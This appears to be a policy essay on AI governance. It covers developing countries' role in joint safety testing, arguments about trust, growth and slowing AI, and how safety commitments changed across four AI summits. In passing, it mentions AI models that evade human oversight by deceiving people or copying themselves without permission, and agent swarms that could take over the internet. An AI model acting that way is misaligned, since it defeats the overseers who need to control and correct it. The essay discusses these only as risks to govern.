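Advocates of inclusion want more countries to help decide what counts as harm, because somebody has to decide that before anyone can test for it. Rich countries could hire translators if they only needed to find mistranslated prompts. In September 2026 developing countries called for a greater role in writing AI rules, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that European rules spread to countries that had no part in writing them, and that these rules often overlook local conditions and limited capacity for enforcement. They contrast the EU's risk categories with the African Union's, which include environmental damage, unequal access and threats to African values. "Global Majority" is their term for the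 countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation.

A longer list of harms recreates the crowding problem within safety, because testing for threats to cultural values takes staff away from other tests. Some readers will also doubt that such testing belongs in safety at all. The reply is that local knowledge often reveals specific dangers that anyone would recognise. Kenya, for example, contributed new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation to the agent exercise.

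Kenya's experience also shows that taking part can bring little control, a pattern Adan and colleagues call "participation without power". They examined the three published joint exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes, whose only African member is Kenya. Kenya judged Kiswahili answers in one exercise and designed tests in the next. Yet they found no record of Kenya running a model in either, and the lead institute's framework determined how Kenya's tests were scored. Four institutes besides the lead contributed substantially to the design, and Kenya's was the only one of them that didn't run models.

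They caution that national income can't fully explain which countries run models in these exercises, since Canada, a rich country, has no record of doing so either. The documents also can't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a different role. But an institute that has never run the tests may be unable to repeat them when a developer releases a new version, which is a safety problem whatever one thinks about fairness.

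The same study covered 12 African evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025. African teams were highly independent in only two of them, and in both they controlled the design of the evaluation and the resources to run it. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this link is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. For a government deciding what to fund, the more useful finding is that costs could be modest. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed only about 20 hours on advanced chips for its main study, and a South African project used university hardware, rented computing and volunteers. These tasks were much simpler than testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and none of the 12 projects had documented access to a proprietary model before its release. Their findings could be used to warn users but came too late to affect the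 decision to release.

Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint tests have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish. They also want funding that outlasts individual projects. Cai and Guan, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, similarly judge inclusion by whether developing countries can evaluate models and regulate what they buy, because adding their names to a list of signatories is easy. By that standard, inclusion has improved the content of some safety tests but done much less to increase the number of countries that can run their own.

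### Whether trust pays for safety

The argument from trust is the most likely to appeal to a finance ministry, because it presents safety as a way to get growth. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that people adopt a new technology when they believe it will reliably help without harming them, and that investors prefer stable, predictable rules. In the multitask model, effort on safety would then make growth easier.

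Their main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by mobile phone. They say its institutional backing and strong security reassured users and made widespread adoption possible. That is plausible, but one success can't show how much of the adoption was due to security. People may have joined because M-PESA was more convenient than carrying cash, or because their relatives already used it.

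Surveys have a similar weakness. If people who trust AI also use it more, trust may have led them to use it, or a good experience may have led them to trust it. Education and income could also affect both. Even if trust does cause adoption, safety measures may not cause trust. A better test would offer the same service in similar districts, add an independent safety check in a randomly chosen half, and tell residents there about it. Higher adoption in those districts would be evidence that the publicized check increased adoption, at least for that service. Both the M-PESA example and the broader claim about investors lack such a comparison.

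Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high across Global Majority communities because of its tangible benefits for development. They believe better safety would accelerate adoption further. It might, but if they are right about trust, those benefits produced it before strong safety systems existed, and a government that wants faster adoption may see little reason to fund such systems.

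Trust helps safety only when people can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. If they can't, advertising can raise trust more cheaply than testing can, and people may rely on systems that don't deserve their trust. "Trusted AI" then becomes a slogan for adoption. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) similarly argues that "sovereignty" and "regulation" lose their meaning when companies control how people use the words.

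Independent testing is the natural reply, since published results would give buyers better evidence than a slogan. A hospital could refuse to buy a diagnostic system that had failed a test in its patients' language, so the developer would lose money by neglecting safety. Testing would work best for faults that affect the buyer. It would give developers much less reason to prevent harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack that someone carries out with their model, because buyers could still have good reason to trust that model for their own use.

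The costs of failure may therefore be a better argument for safety than trust is. Wiaterek and colleagues cite the 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which they say cost about 2.4% of the country's annual output. They also put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at $4.12 billion, or 10% of GDP, but this estimate needs caution because the two figures together imply that the whole continent's output was about $41 billion, far below its true size. Costa Rica's losses came from conventional computer crime, so they don't measure how much AI safety work would save. But they show that a security failure can do enough economic damage to concern a finance minister, whether or not the public trusted the system beforehand.

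## The view that growth and access deserve more of the agenda

Some people accept that safety now gets a smaller share of the agenda and think the change was right, or at least tolerable. They fall into two camps with little in common. Those who put growth first mostly want fewer rules, while those who put development and present harms first often want stricter rules than any summit has produced, but for harms other than the ones that dominated discussion at Bletchley.

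### Growth first

JD Vance, the American vice president, made the case for growth at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He added that safety concerns would not all be dropped, "but focus matters". Like the critics of crowded agendas, he assumed that leaders can attend to only a few things, but he wanted them to focus on growth, because time spent on safety would leave less for the power plants and chip factories that he thought would decide the future of AI.

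Supporters of JD Vance's approach to AI saw it as a change of direction. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be able to build new technology without first getting official approval.

Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He credited America's lead in AI to its open regulatory environment. That may be part of the explanation, but the United States also has deep capital markets and strong universities, and he offered no comparison that would separate these causes. He also argued that restrictions would favour companies that are already ahead, so when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent.

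That suspicion became central in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but President Trump did not. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that the United States would lose the race to China if it regulated hastily. Trump's position was less absolute than his posts suggest, since later that month he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on their internal controls.

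Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports Trump's claim that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. But *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on the same day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering", and that many in China saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Beijing might still welcome the campaign privately. The race with China is an argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against a standard that both countries adopt, or one that barely delays the leader, such as incident reporting.

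Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train advanced models, argues for speed without relying on competition with China. He told CBS News that America should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anybody else" (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He calls the choice between speed and safety a false one, and thinks a company should stop and fix a product if it feels the product is out of control. According to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, he also puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

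In Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explains why companies might stop without being told to. He argues that alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) is becoming one of the main differences between good and bad products. Companies also face heavy liability if their models cause harm. Meta itself had delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

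Liability partly fills the gap in the argument from trust, because people harmed by a model can sue even if they never bought it. But a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer worth $50 billion would lose everything in an accident that cost $50 billion and would lose no more in one that cost $500 billion, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent the larger accident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

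David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, responded to the calls for a slowdown by telling the companies to slow down if their models scared them, but to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation of models but opposed limits negotiated by the leading laboratories because, he said, "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective" (Asianet Newsable, *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*, 2026).

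Opponents of a slowdown have money at stake too. Several large AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after Amodei's essay, and Nvidia sells more chips when laboratories compete to build AI faster. Examining motives therefore does little to resolve the dispute. Dorsey's distinction between outside tests and a pace agreed among the leading laboratories is more useful. Outside tests can catch an incumbent's faults as easily as a newcomer's, while an agreed limit on pace may keep the leaders ahead.

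### When delay is worth its cost

The strongest argument for growth is the opportunity cost of delaying AI. If AI will cure diseases and raise incomes, people die or stay poor while they wait for it. Regulators face the same problem with new medicines, where faster approval can save patients who would otherwise die waiting.

A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let *B* be the benefit that people lose by waiting one more year, and *L* the loss if the technology causes a catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers release it now, and *q* the chance if they wait a year. Waiting is worth it when

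(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *B*

In an invented example, a technology would bring benefits worth $300 billion a year, including a monetary value for the lives it saves. A catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. Safety work lowers the risk quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Delay | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Benefits given up | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $1,000 billion | $0 | $1,000 billion |
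| 1 year | 3% | $600 billion | $300 billion | $900 billion |
| 2 years | 2% | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 3 years | 1.5% | $300 billion | $900 billion | $1,200 billion |

One year of delay is best. A second year would cost $300 billion but prevent only $200 billion of expected losses. If safety work didn't reduce the 5% risk, any delay would be a waste. If the catastrophe would cost $200 trillion instead, three years would be the best of the four options. The best choice depends almost entirely on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, and nobody knows either number.

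The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence allowed everyone to keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, therefore increases life expectancy if

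(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33%.

The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Once Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is often a few years, or less if the initial risk is low. The delay is also shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A government following this advice would need good safety tests to know when to end the pause.

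Bostrom explicitly counts only people who are alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this approach leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation about their wellbeing. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He also thinks anyone who takes such a risk for the whole world needs the consent of a solid majority of its people.

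Under other assumptions, the limit is much lower. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner would tolerate a one-off extinction risk at the moment transformative AI takes over only if it were below 0.28%. Even if the probability of disaster were at the bottom of the range AI experts give, the planner would spend at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. Because the limit can move from 97% to 0.28% depending on the assumptions, politicians can learn more from it about those assumptions than about when to launch.

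Vance and Trump talked about jobs, industry and national power. These benefits are much smaller than the thousand years of life in Bostrom's argument, so his very high tolerance for risk doesn't carry over to their case. The argument also counts against a safety standard only to the extent that the standard causes delay. By this reasoning, a two-year pause is a large loss, but a test that outsiders run while the developer prepares a launch might add only a few days.

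*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to quantify the effects of deliberately slowing AI development. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI models more capable, and safety research. Stretching the same development over more months doesn't help, because each advance is as dangerous as before and people live with dangerous AI models for longer. A slowdown helps only if the extra time goes into safety research.

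In Gan's scenario, the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. If it spends the first year entirely on safety, it ends the year with four times its original computing power and can carry out its planned development using an eighth of the total instead of half. The rest can go to more safety research. In the most cautious version, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything in the first two years. If safety research is more productive, the smallest loss to customers under this kind of policy is 4.1%.

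The 75% is a judgement that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate the trade-off and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan also acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. That amount is *p* − *q* in the simple rule, and people who disagree about a slowdown are often guessing different values for it.

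### What rules have cost so far

The cost of rules is easier to study. In Paris, Vance said that smaller firms faced endless compliance costs under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and that some had blocked European users. He gave no figures. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Relative to American ventures, European ones closed fewer deals after that date and raised less money per deal.

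This is evidence that a technology rule can discourage investment, and it supports Vance's position better than his speech did. But it covers a short period, and comparing two regions can't easily distinguish money investors withheld altogether from money they moved to America. A privacy law that applies to nearly every business with European customers is also a poor guide to the cost of testing a handful of frontier models.

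When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI systems, and that verifying compliance would cost another 2–5%. The Commission was forecasting the burden of its own proposal, before legislators added duties for general-purpose models, so the figures provide very little information about frontier AI.

Averages also hide the problem Vance raised about incumbents. Suppose compliance costs €200,000 regardless of a firm's size. A start-up with a budget of €1 million would spend a fifth of it on compliance, while a company with a budget of €1 billion would spend 0.02%. This is a good reason to exempt small developers or to limit the strictest duties to the most capable models, but a weaker reason to have no duties.

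The usual reply to these studies is that they measure what rules cost but leave out the harm they prevent. A venture capital database records a deal that fell through, but not a leak of medical data that never happened because a company had deleted the data. In the simple rule, the studies help to estimate *B* but not (*p* − *q*) × *L*, so they can't show that a rule's cost exceeds the expected harm it prevents. But someone who defends a costly rule should be able to say roughly which harms it prevents and how often they would otherwise occur.

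### Development and present harms first

The second camp argues that a few rich governments and large laboratories set the 2023 agenda by defining safety around their own worries. Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, wrote in the Deccan Herald that the Bletchley summit felt disconnected from public concerns even at the time. More than 100 signatories, including human rights organisations and trade unions, had sent the British prime minister an open letter about harms people were already suffering, such as management by algorithm, inaccurate profiling and biometric surveillance. Civil society groups that attended the summit complained that it treated a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on AI.

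Indian officials made a more hopeful case for a wide agenda. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series hosted by a developing country, and India's IT ministry said the summit would shape a vision of AI "that truly serves the many, not just the few", according to Africanews' *Global AI impact summit opens in Delhi amid jobs and safety fears* (2026). Panels discussed topics such as how AI could make India's dangerous roads safer. MK Dutta, who directs an AI centre at Amity University, argued in The Federal's *Will AI summit deliver outcomes benefiting Global South?* (2026) that AI will remain limited to big companies and people at the higher end unless it becomes affordable. India applies the same reasoning in its AI budget, which includes subsidised chips.

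This case is stronger in poor countries, where rejecting an imperfect tool often means giving up more. In a hypothetical district with one doctor for 50,000 people, a diagnostic tool that misses one case in ten may still save many lives, because most patients would otherwise see nobody. A rich country with plenty of doctors might sensibly reject the same tool. The Indian government also has considerable influence over the price of computing power at home, but much less over how a laboratory in California trains its next model.

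But a danger that rich countries noticed first can also threaten poorer ones. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most. The critique of Bletchley is persuasive about who should have attended and which harms the summit neglected, but it doesn't show that the governments there were wrong about catastrophic risk.

Not all of these critics want safety to have less force. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to America's Federal Trade Commission, said that the voluntary commitments companies make at summits mostly let them "grade their own homework". If she is right, the promises that critics of crowded agendas regret losing were never worth much. Her objection also applies to Zuckerberg's reliance on companies' own judgement. It supports independent testing and binding rules, which Vance would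 like even less than voluntary pledges.

Tennison partly disagrees about what Bletchley achieved. She thinks the summit, though exclusive, came closer than any later one to concrete government commitments with tangible requirements for technology companies. Her view counts against the belief that widening the agenda was pure gain, even though she had wanted it widened.

The New Delhi summit also disappointed many people in this camp. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, which studies the ethics of technology, warned against treating the spread of AI as proof that it does good, and called on India to invest in evaluation and guardrails. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed the summit's 793 public events and found that government bodies had helped to organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry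 associations another 35%. Labour leaders and human rights defenders had nothing comparable to the chief executives' roundtable. Tennison concluded that the summit's real objective was to drive adoption, despite its banners about inclusion.

Present harms did get some attention. Prothom Alo's *India hosts AI summit as safety concerns grow* describes the backlash a month before the summit against Elon Musk's AI tool Grok, which had let users make sexualised pictures of real people, including children. Kelly Forbes of the AI Asia Pacific Institute said such harms were moving child safety up the agenda. But if a summit moves time from catastrophic risk to investment announcements, supporters of growth get what they wanted, while advocates for the poor mostly just see their language used to justify the change.

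### Where the three views part

How much risk to accept for how much growth is partly a question of values, and people with the same facts will answer it differently. But the three views also disagree about four matters of fact:

1. Has safety lost ground? Vance and the critics of crowded agendas both think leaders' attention has moved elsewhere, while Indian officials say that safety never left the agenda.
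2. If safety has lost ground, did crowding cause it? Vance's speech suggests a rival explanation, because his government didn't lose sight of safety in a long list of topics. It argued openly for focusing on something else.
3. Do duties to promote growth weaken safety regulators? They should if the two jobs compete for the same staff and growth brings bigger rewards. If Huang is right that speed and safety are a false choice, a regulator could pursue both without much loss.
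4. Does development aid weaken safety standards or widen their reach? Supporters of issue linkage expect aid to bring in countries that would otherwise stay out. Sceptics expect the aid to be popular and the safety duties attached to it to go unenforced.

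## What the AI summits promised, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are the easiest place to check whether safety has become less of a priority, because governments published a declaration at each one. The summits were held at Bletchley in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. All four declarations are short, and none is legally binding. The last two contain much less about safety than the first two. But the most specific promises came from Seoul, even though governments had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda there.

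### The words in the four declarations

The word counts below are crude and depend on the counting rule. They cover each text's body and headings, but not its title or list of signatories. The count for "safety" includes only that word, while the count for "risk" also includes "risks" and "risk-based". The last two columns include related words such as "innovative", "inclusive" and "accessible". The themes are the ones the hosts used to organise each summit.

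The four texts are the Bletchley Declaration (about 1,135 words) and the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024, about 682 words), both published by the UK government; the Paris statement (2025, about 796 words), in the Prime Minister of Canada's copy; and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026, about 916 words), from the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

| Text | Themes | Signatories | Refusals | "Safety" per 1,000 words | "Risk" | "Growth" or "innovation" | "Inclusion" or "access" |
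|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 | 28 countries and the EU | None reported | 11 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | 3 | 10 countries and the EU | China | 12 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Paris Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | 5 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
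| New Delhi AI Impact Summit Declaration | 7 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None among the leading AI powers | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, records that China did not sign in Seoul. Most Bletchley countries didn't sign the Seoul Declaration either, because it came from a small leaders' session, but China also did not sign the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the next day. The five Paris themes are the workstreams listed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025): public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and trust, safety and security. The New Delhi total, from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), is as of 24 February and includes the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development,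 so the number of countries is 89.

These texts are so short that one more use of a word changes its rate by about one. The difference between 6 and 7 is therefore meaningless, but the fall in "safety" from 11 to zero is real. As Anda Bologa of CEPA wrote, the New Delhi declaration doesn't use "risk" or "safety". It doesn't use "safe" either.

Her quotation from the declaration is less accurate. She quotes it as mentioning that "potential security aspects remain important", but in the official text "deepening our understanding" of those aspects remains important. In the same sentence, governments also recognised the importance of security itself, alongside voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation.

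However, counting only "safety" exaggerates the change, because the drafters used other words for some of the same things. The New Delhi working group on this subject was called "safe and trusted AI", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, but the declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". A wider count adds "safe", "secure", "security", "trust" and words such as "trustworthy", but excludes "food security" and "cybersecurity", which are separate subjects. It gives rates of 16 for Bletchley, 23 for Seoul, 15 for Paris and 10 for New Delhi. On this count, the rate falls by a little under 40% from Bletchley to New Delhi, instead of 100%, and Seoul has the highest rate.

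The wider count is also too generous because these words are not synonyms. "Secure" can mean that thieves cannot steal a model, but such a model could still help someone make a pathogen. "Trusted" may describe only how users feel. The New Delhi declaration also has no substitute for "risk", and it omits "harm" and "misuse", so someone could read it all without learning which dangers its signatories feared. At Bletchley, many of the same governments had named cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control as areas of concern.

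Counting only the word "inclusion" would also be misleading. New Delhi was the summit most concerned with inclusion, yet its declaration contains neither "inclusion" nor "inclusive". It uses "access" and "democratizing" AI instead.

The low rate for "risk" at Seoul is misleading for a different reason. The leaders' declaration was the shortest of the four texts, and the detail was in the ministers' statement, issued the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints both. The ministers used "risk" 22 times and gave six paragraphs to safety, four to innovation and three to inclusivity.

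### What governments and companies promised in Seoul

At Bletchley, governments mostly promised further work on frontier AI: they would identify its risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them and develop policies suited to their own countries. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They set no deadline beyond a hope of meeting again in 2024, and made nobody responsible for checking progress.

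A smaller group met on the second day at Bletchley to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recognised the importance of bringing governments and AI developers together. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. The summits therefore had a smaller core group from the start, even though the larger Bletchley meeting included China.

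In Seoul, the ministers went further and planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards. A model might cross one by meaningfully helping a non-state group to make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the plan as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

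Companies made the strongest promise. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 companies from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The framework should set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

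For example, a company might decide never to release a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. It would test each new model for that ability, report how close the model came, and add safeguards if it came too close. If the safeguards failed, the company would have to cancel the release, however much the training had cost.

The commitments gave the companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or do commercial harm that outweighs the benefit to society, though it should still share more detail with trusted outsiders such as its government. It may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. The commitments provide for no inspector or penalty and left checking to outsiders. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*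 (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, mentions a civil society tracker of the commitments that appeared after the deadline of 10 February 2025.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counts 20 signatories: the original 16 companies and four that joined later. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of companies that have published a framework, shows that 12 of the 20 had done so. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI, 01.AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute in the Emirates had not published one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

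Among the original 16, ten had published a framework, four had not, and IBM and Samsung had done part of the work. Ten out of 16 is a fair result for a voluntary promise, but it overstates what the summit achieved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the commitments as inspired by those frameworks. Only the other 13 still had to publish one, and seven did. Some of those seven might have done so without the summit, as competitors already had, although a public deadline probably helped.

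Publishing a framework is also an easy requirement to meet. Many of the frameworks are vague about what would make the company stop, so an outsider often can't tell whether it has kept its word. They are still better than nothing, because a regulator or journalist can quote them back at the company.

The governments also had a deadline from Seoul, but judging by the summit texts, they kept less of their promise than the companies did. Neither their Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains thresholds for severe risk or mentions work on them, though officials may have made progress in other settings.

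### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement includes several concrete projects, but almost none of them concerns safety. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. Signatories also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use, and wanted a network of observatories to study its effects on work. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see.

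In Paris, governments spent their effort on new subjects and became vaguer about frontier risk. That fits the idea of dilution well. It is weaker evidence of displacement, because the French hosts may have cared less about frontier risk regardless of what else was on the programme.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit text, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. According to CEPA, they objected that it would slow innovation and did not do enough on security. The American objection, about innovation, matches JD Vance's speech at the summit, but a government that wanted stronger language on security is unlikely to have lost interest in safety. Refusals are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each government wanted changed.

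The New Delhi declaration drew far more support by committing its signatories to very little. It sets no deadlines and does not require anyone to report. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, at least once under each of the seven thematic headings. Governments "take note" of a charter on access to AI and a platform for sharing successful uses, and they "recognize" a collection of tools for trustworthy AI.

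The declaration's promises on growth are just as weak as those on safety. This counts against the claim that growth pushed safety out of the text, because if the drafters had focused on growth at safety's expense, the promises on growth should be firmer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction of watered-down outputs on every subject describes the declaration better.

Growth depended less on a strong declaration, though, because companies invest when they expect a profit. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported "a $200 billion boost" alongside the text. But a common limit on dangerous models exists only if governments or companies agree on one, so equally weak promises on safety and growth can hurt safety more.

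The United States, China and Russia all signed in New Delhi. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance of AI. If so, the United States could sign because the text required nothing of it. A host that wanted all three countries to sign had good reason to drop any sentence that one of them disliked, and would have had the same reason if the summit had covered only one theme.

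Nine days before the leaders' meeting, delegations in Brussels already had a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026). Its section on secure and trusted AI matches the final version word for word, so the summit's crowded agenda of seven subjects can't explain the absence of "safety". The officials who prepared the text might have been overstretched earlier, but they might equally have chosen a word that more governments would accept.

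Companies also made new promises in New Delhi. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* describes two, made by global frontier companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen. The first is to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and productivity. The second is to strengthen evaluations in more languages and contexts, which should help catch the weak safeguards that the government institutes found outside English. The second promise is a safety measure, but as IANS describes them, neither sets a threshold at which a company would hold back a model, so they supplement the Seoul commitments without renewing them.

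### The work that continued

Some of the most substantial safety work from the first two summits continued after the theme changed, although it barely features in the later declarations. This work includes an international scientific report on advanced AI, which Velasco and colleagues credit the series with commissioning, and the AI safety institutes they say it inspired governments to create.

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began with an interim edition at the Seoul summit. More than 90 experts contributed to the first full edition (2025), which was ready for the Paris summit. A second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed a year later, and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wrote in its foreword that the New Delhi summit would showcase it. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration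 mentions the report.

Officials did change how they justified safety research. Narayan wrote that a shared understanding of AI's capabilities would "build trust, enable adoption" and help AI deliver prosperity. The foreword to the 2025 edition contains the same argument, that nobody will adopt AI without safety. These ministers presented safety research as a contribution to growth, which may have helped it survive at summits devoted to other things. It could also make the research easier to cut if adoption rises without it.

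In Seoul, the leaders stated a "shared ambition" to develop a network of AI safety institutes, with no date or budget. Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* records this as an agreement to establish the network, which is firmer than what they signed. The members still went on to run joint tests of AI agents and of models in several languages. They now call the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the summits did, but the joint tests are better evidence of what the institutes do than the name is.

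Ministers described the thresholds in detail and set a target date, but no shared set appeared in Paris. The network had only an ambition behind it, yet it published results. One likely reason is that specialists can test a model together without asking their leaders to accept a limit on anyone's products. Specific promises are therefore easier for outsiders to check, but specificity is a poor guide to whether governments will deliver.

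At New Delhi, the safe and trusted AI working group was expected to produce two things. One was a collection of evaluation and bias-reduction tools, which it delivered as the Trusted AI Commons. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a review from an Indian think tank, India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and countries choose which tools to use. Users have no compliance duties. By the end of February, UNICEF and 22 countries had endorsed the Commons, including Brazil, Britain, France, Japan and Nigeria, but not the United States. Only about a quarter of the countries that signed the declaration endorsed its main safety product, even though endorsement required almost nothing of them.

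Before the summit, Transformer reported that the group's other product would be a global governance framework. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a "Guidance Note on AI Governance", and the declaration calls the guidance voluntary. If this note is what became of the framework, the plan was clearly diluted.

Some safety work was new. Digital Watch reports that the Global South AI Safety Research Network started with five projects: tests in several languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for governments buying AI, better evaluation methods, and an evaluation of health information systems. Most of this work concerns present harm, with very little on catastrophic risk.

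### Why Seoul is hard to explain by crowding alone

Seoul produced stronger safety commitments than Bletchley despite having more aims, so adding aims was not enough to weaken safety. Governments went from one theme to three, put all three in the declaration's title and called them "inter-related goals". They still agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, and secured the most demanding company promises of the series. Across the four summits, the number of themes rose steadily from one to seven, while the safety commitments grew stronger at first and then weakened.

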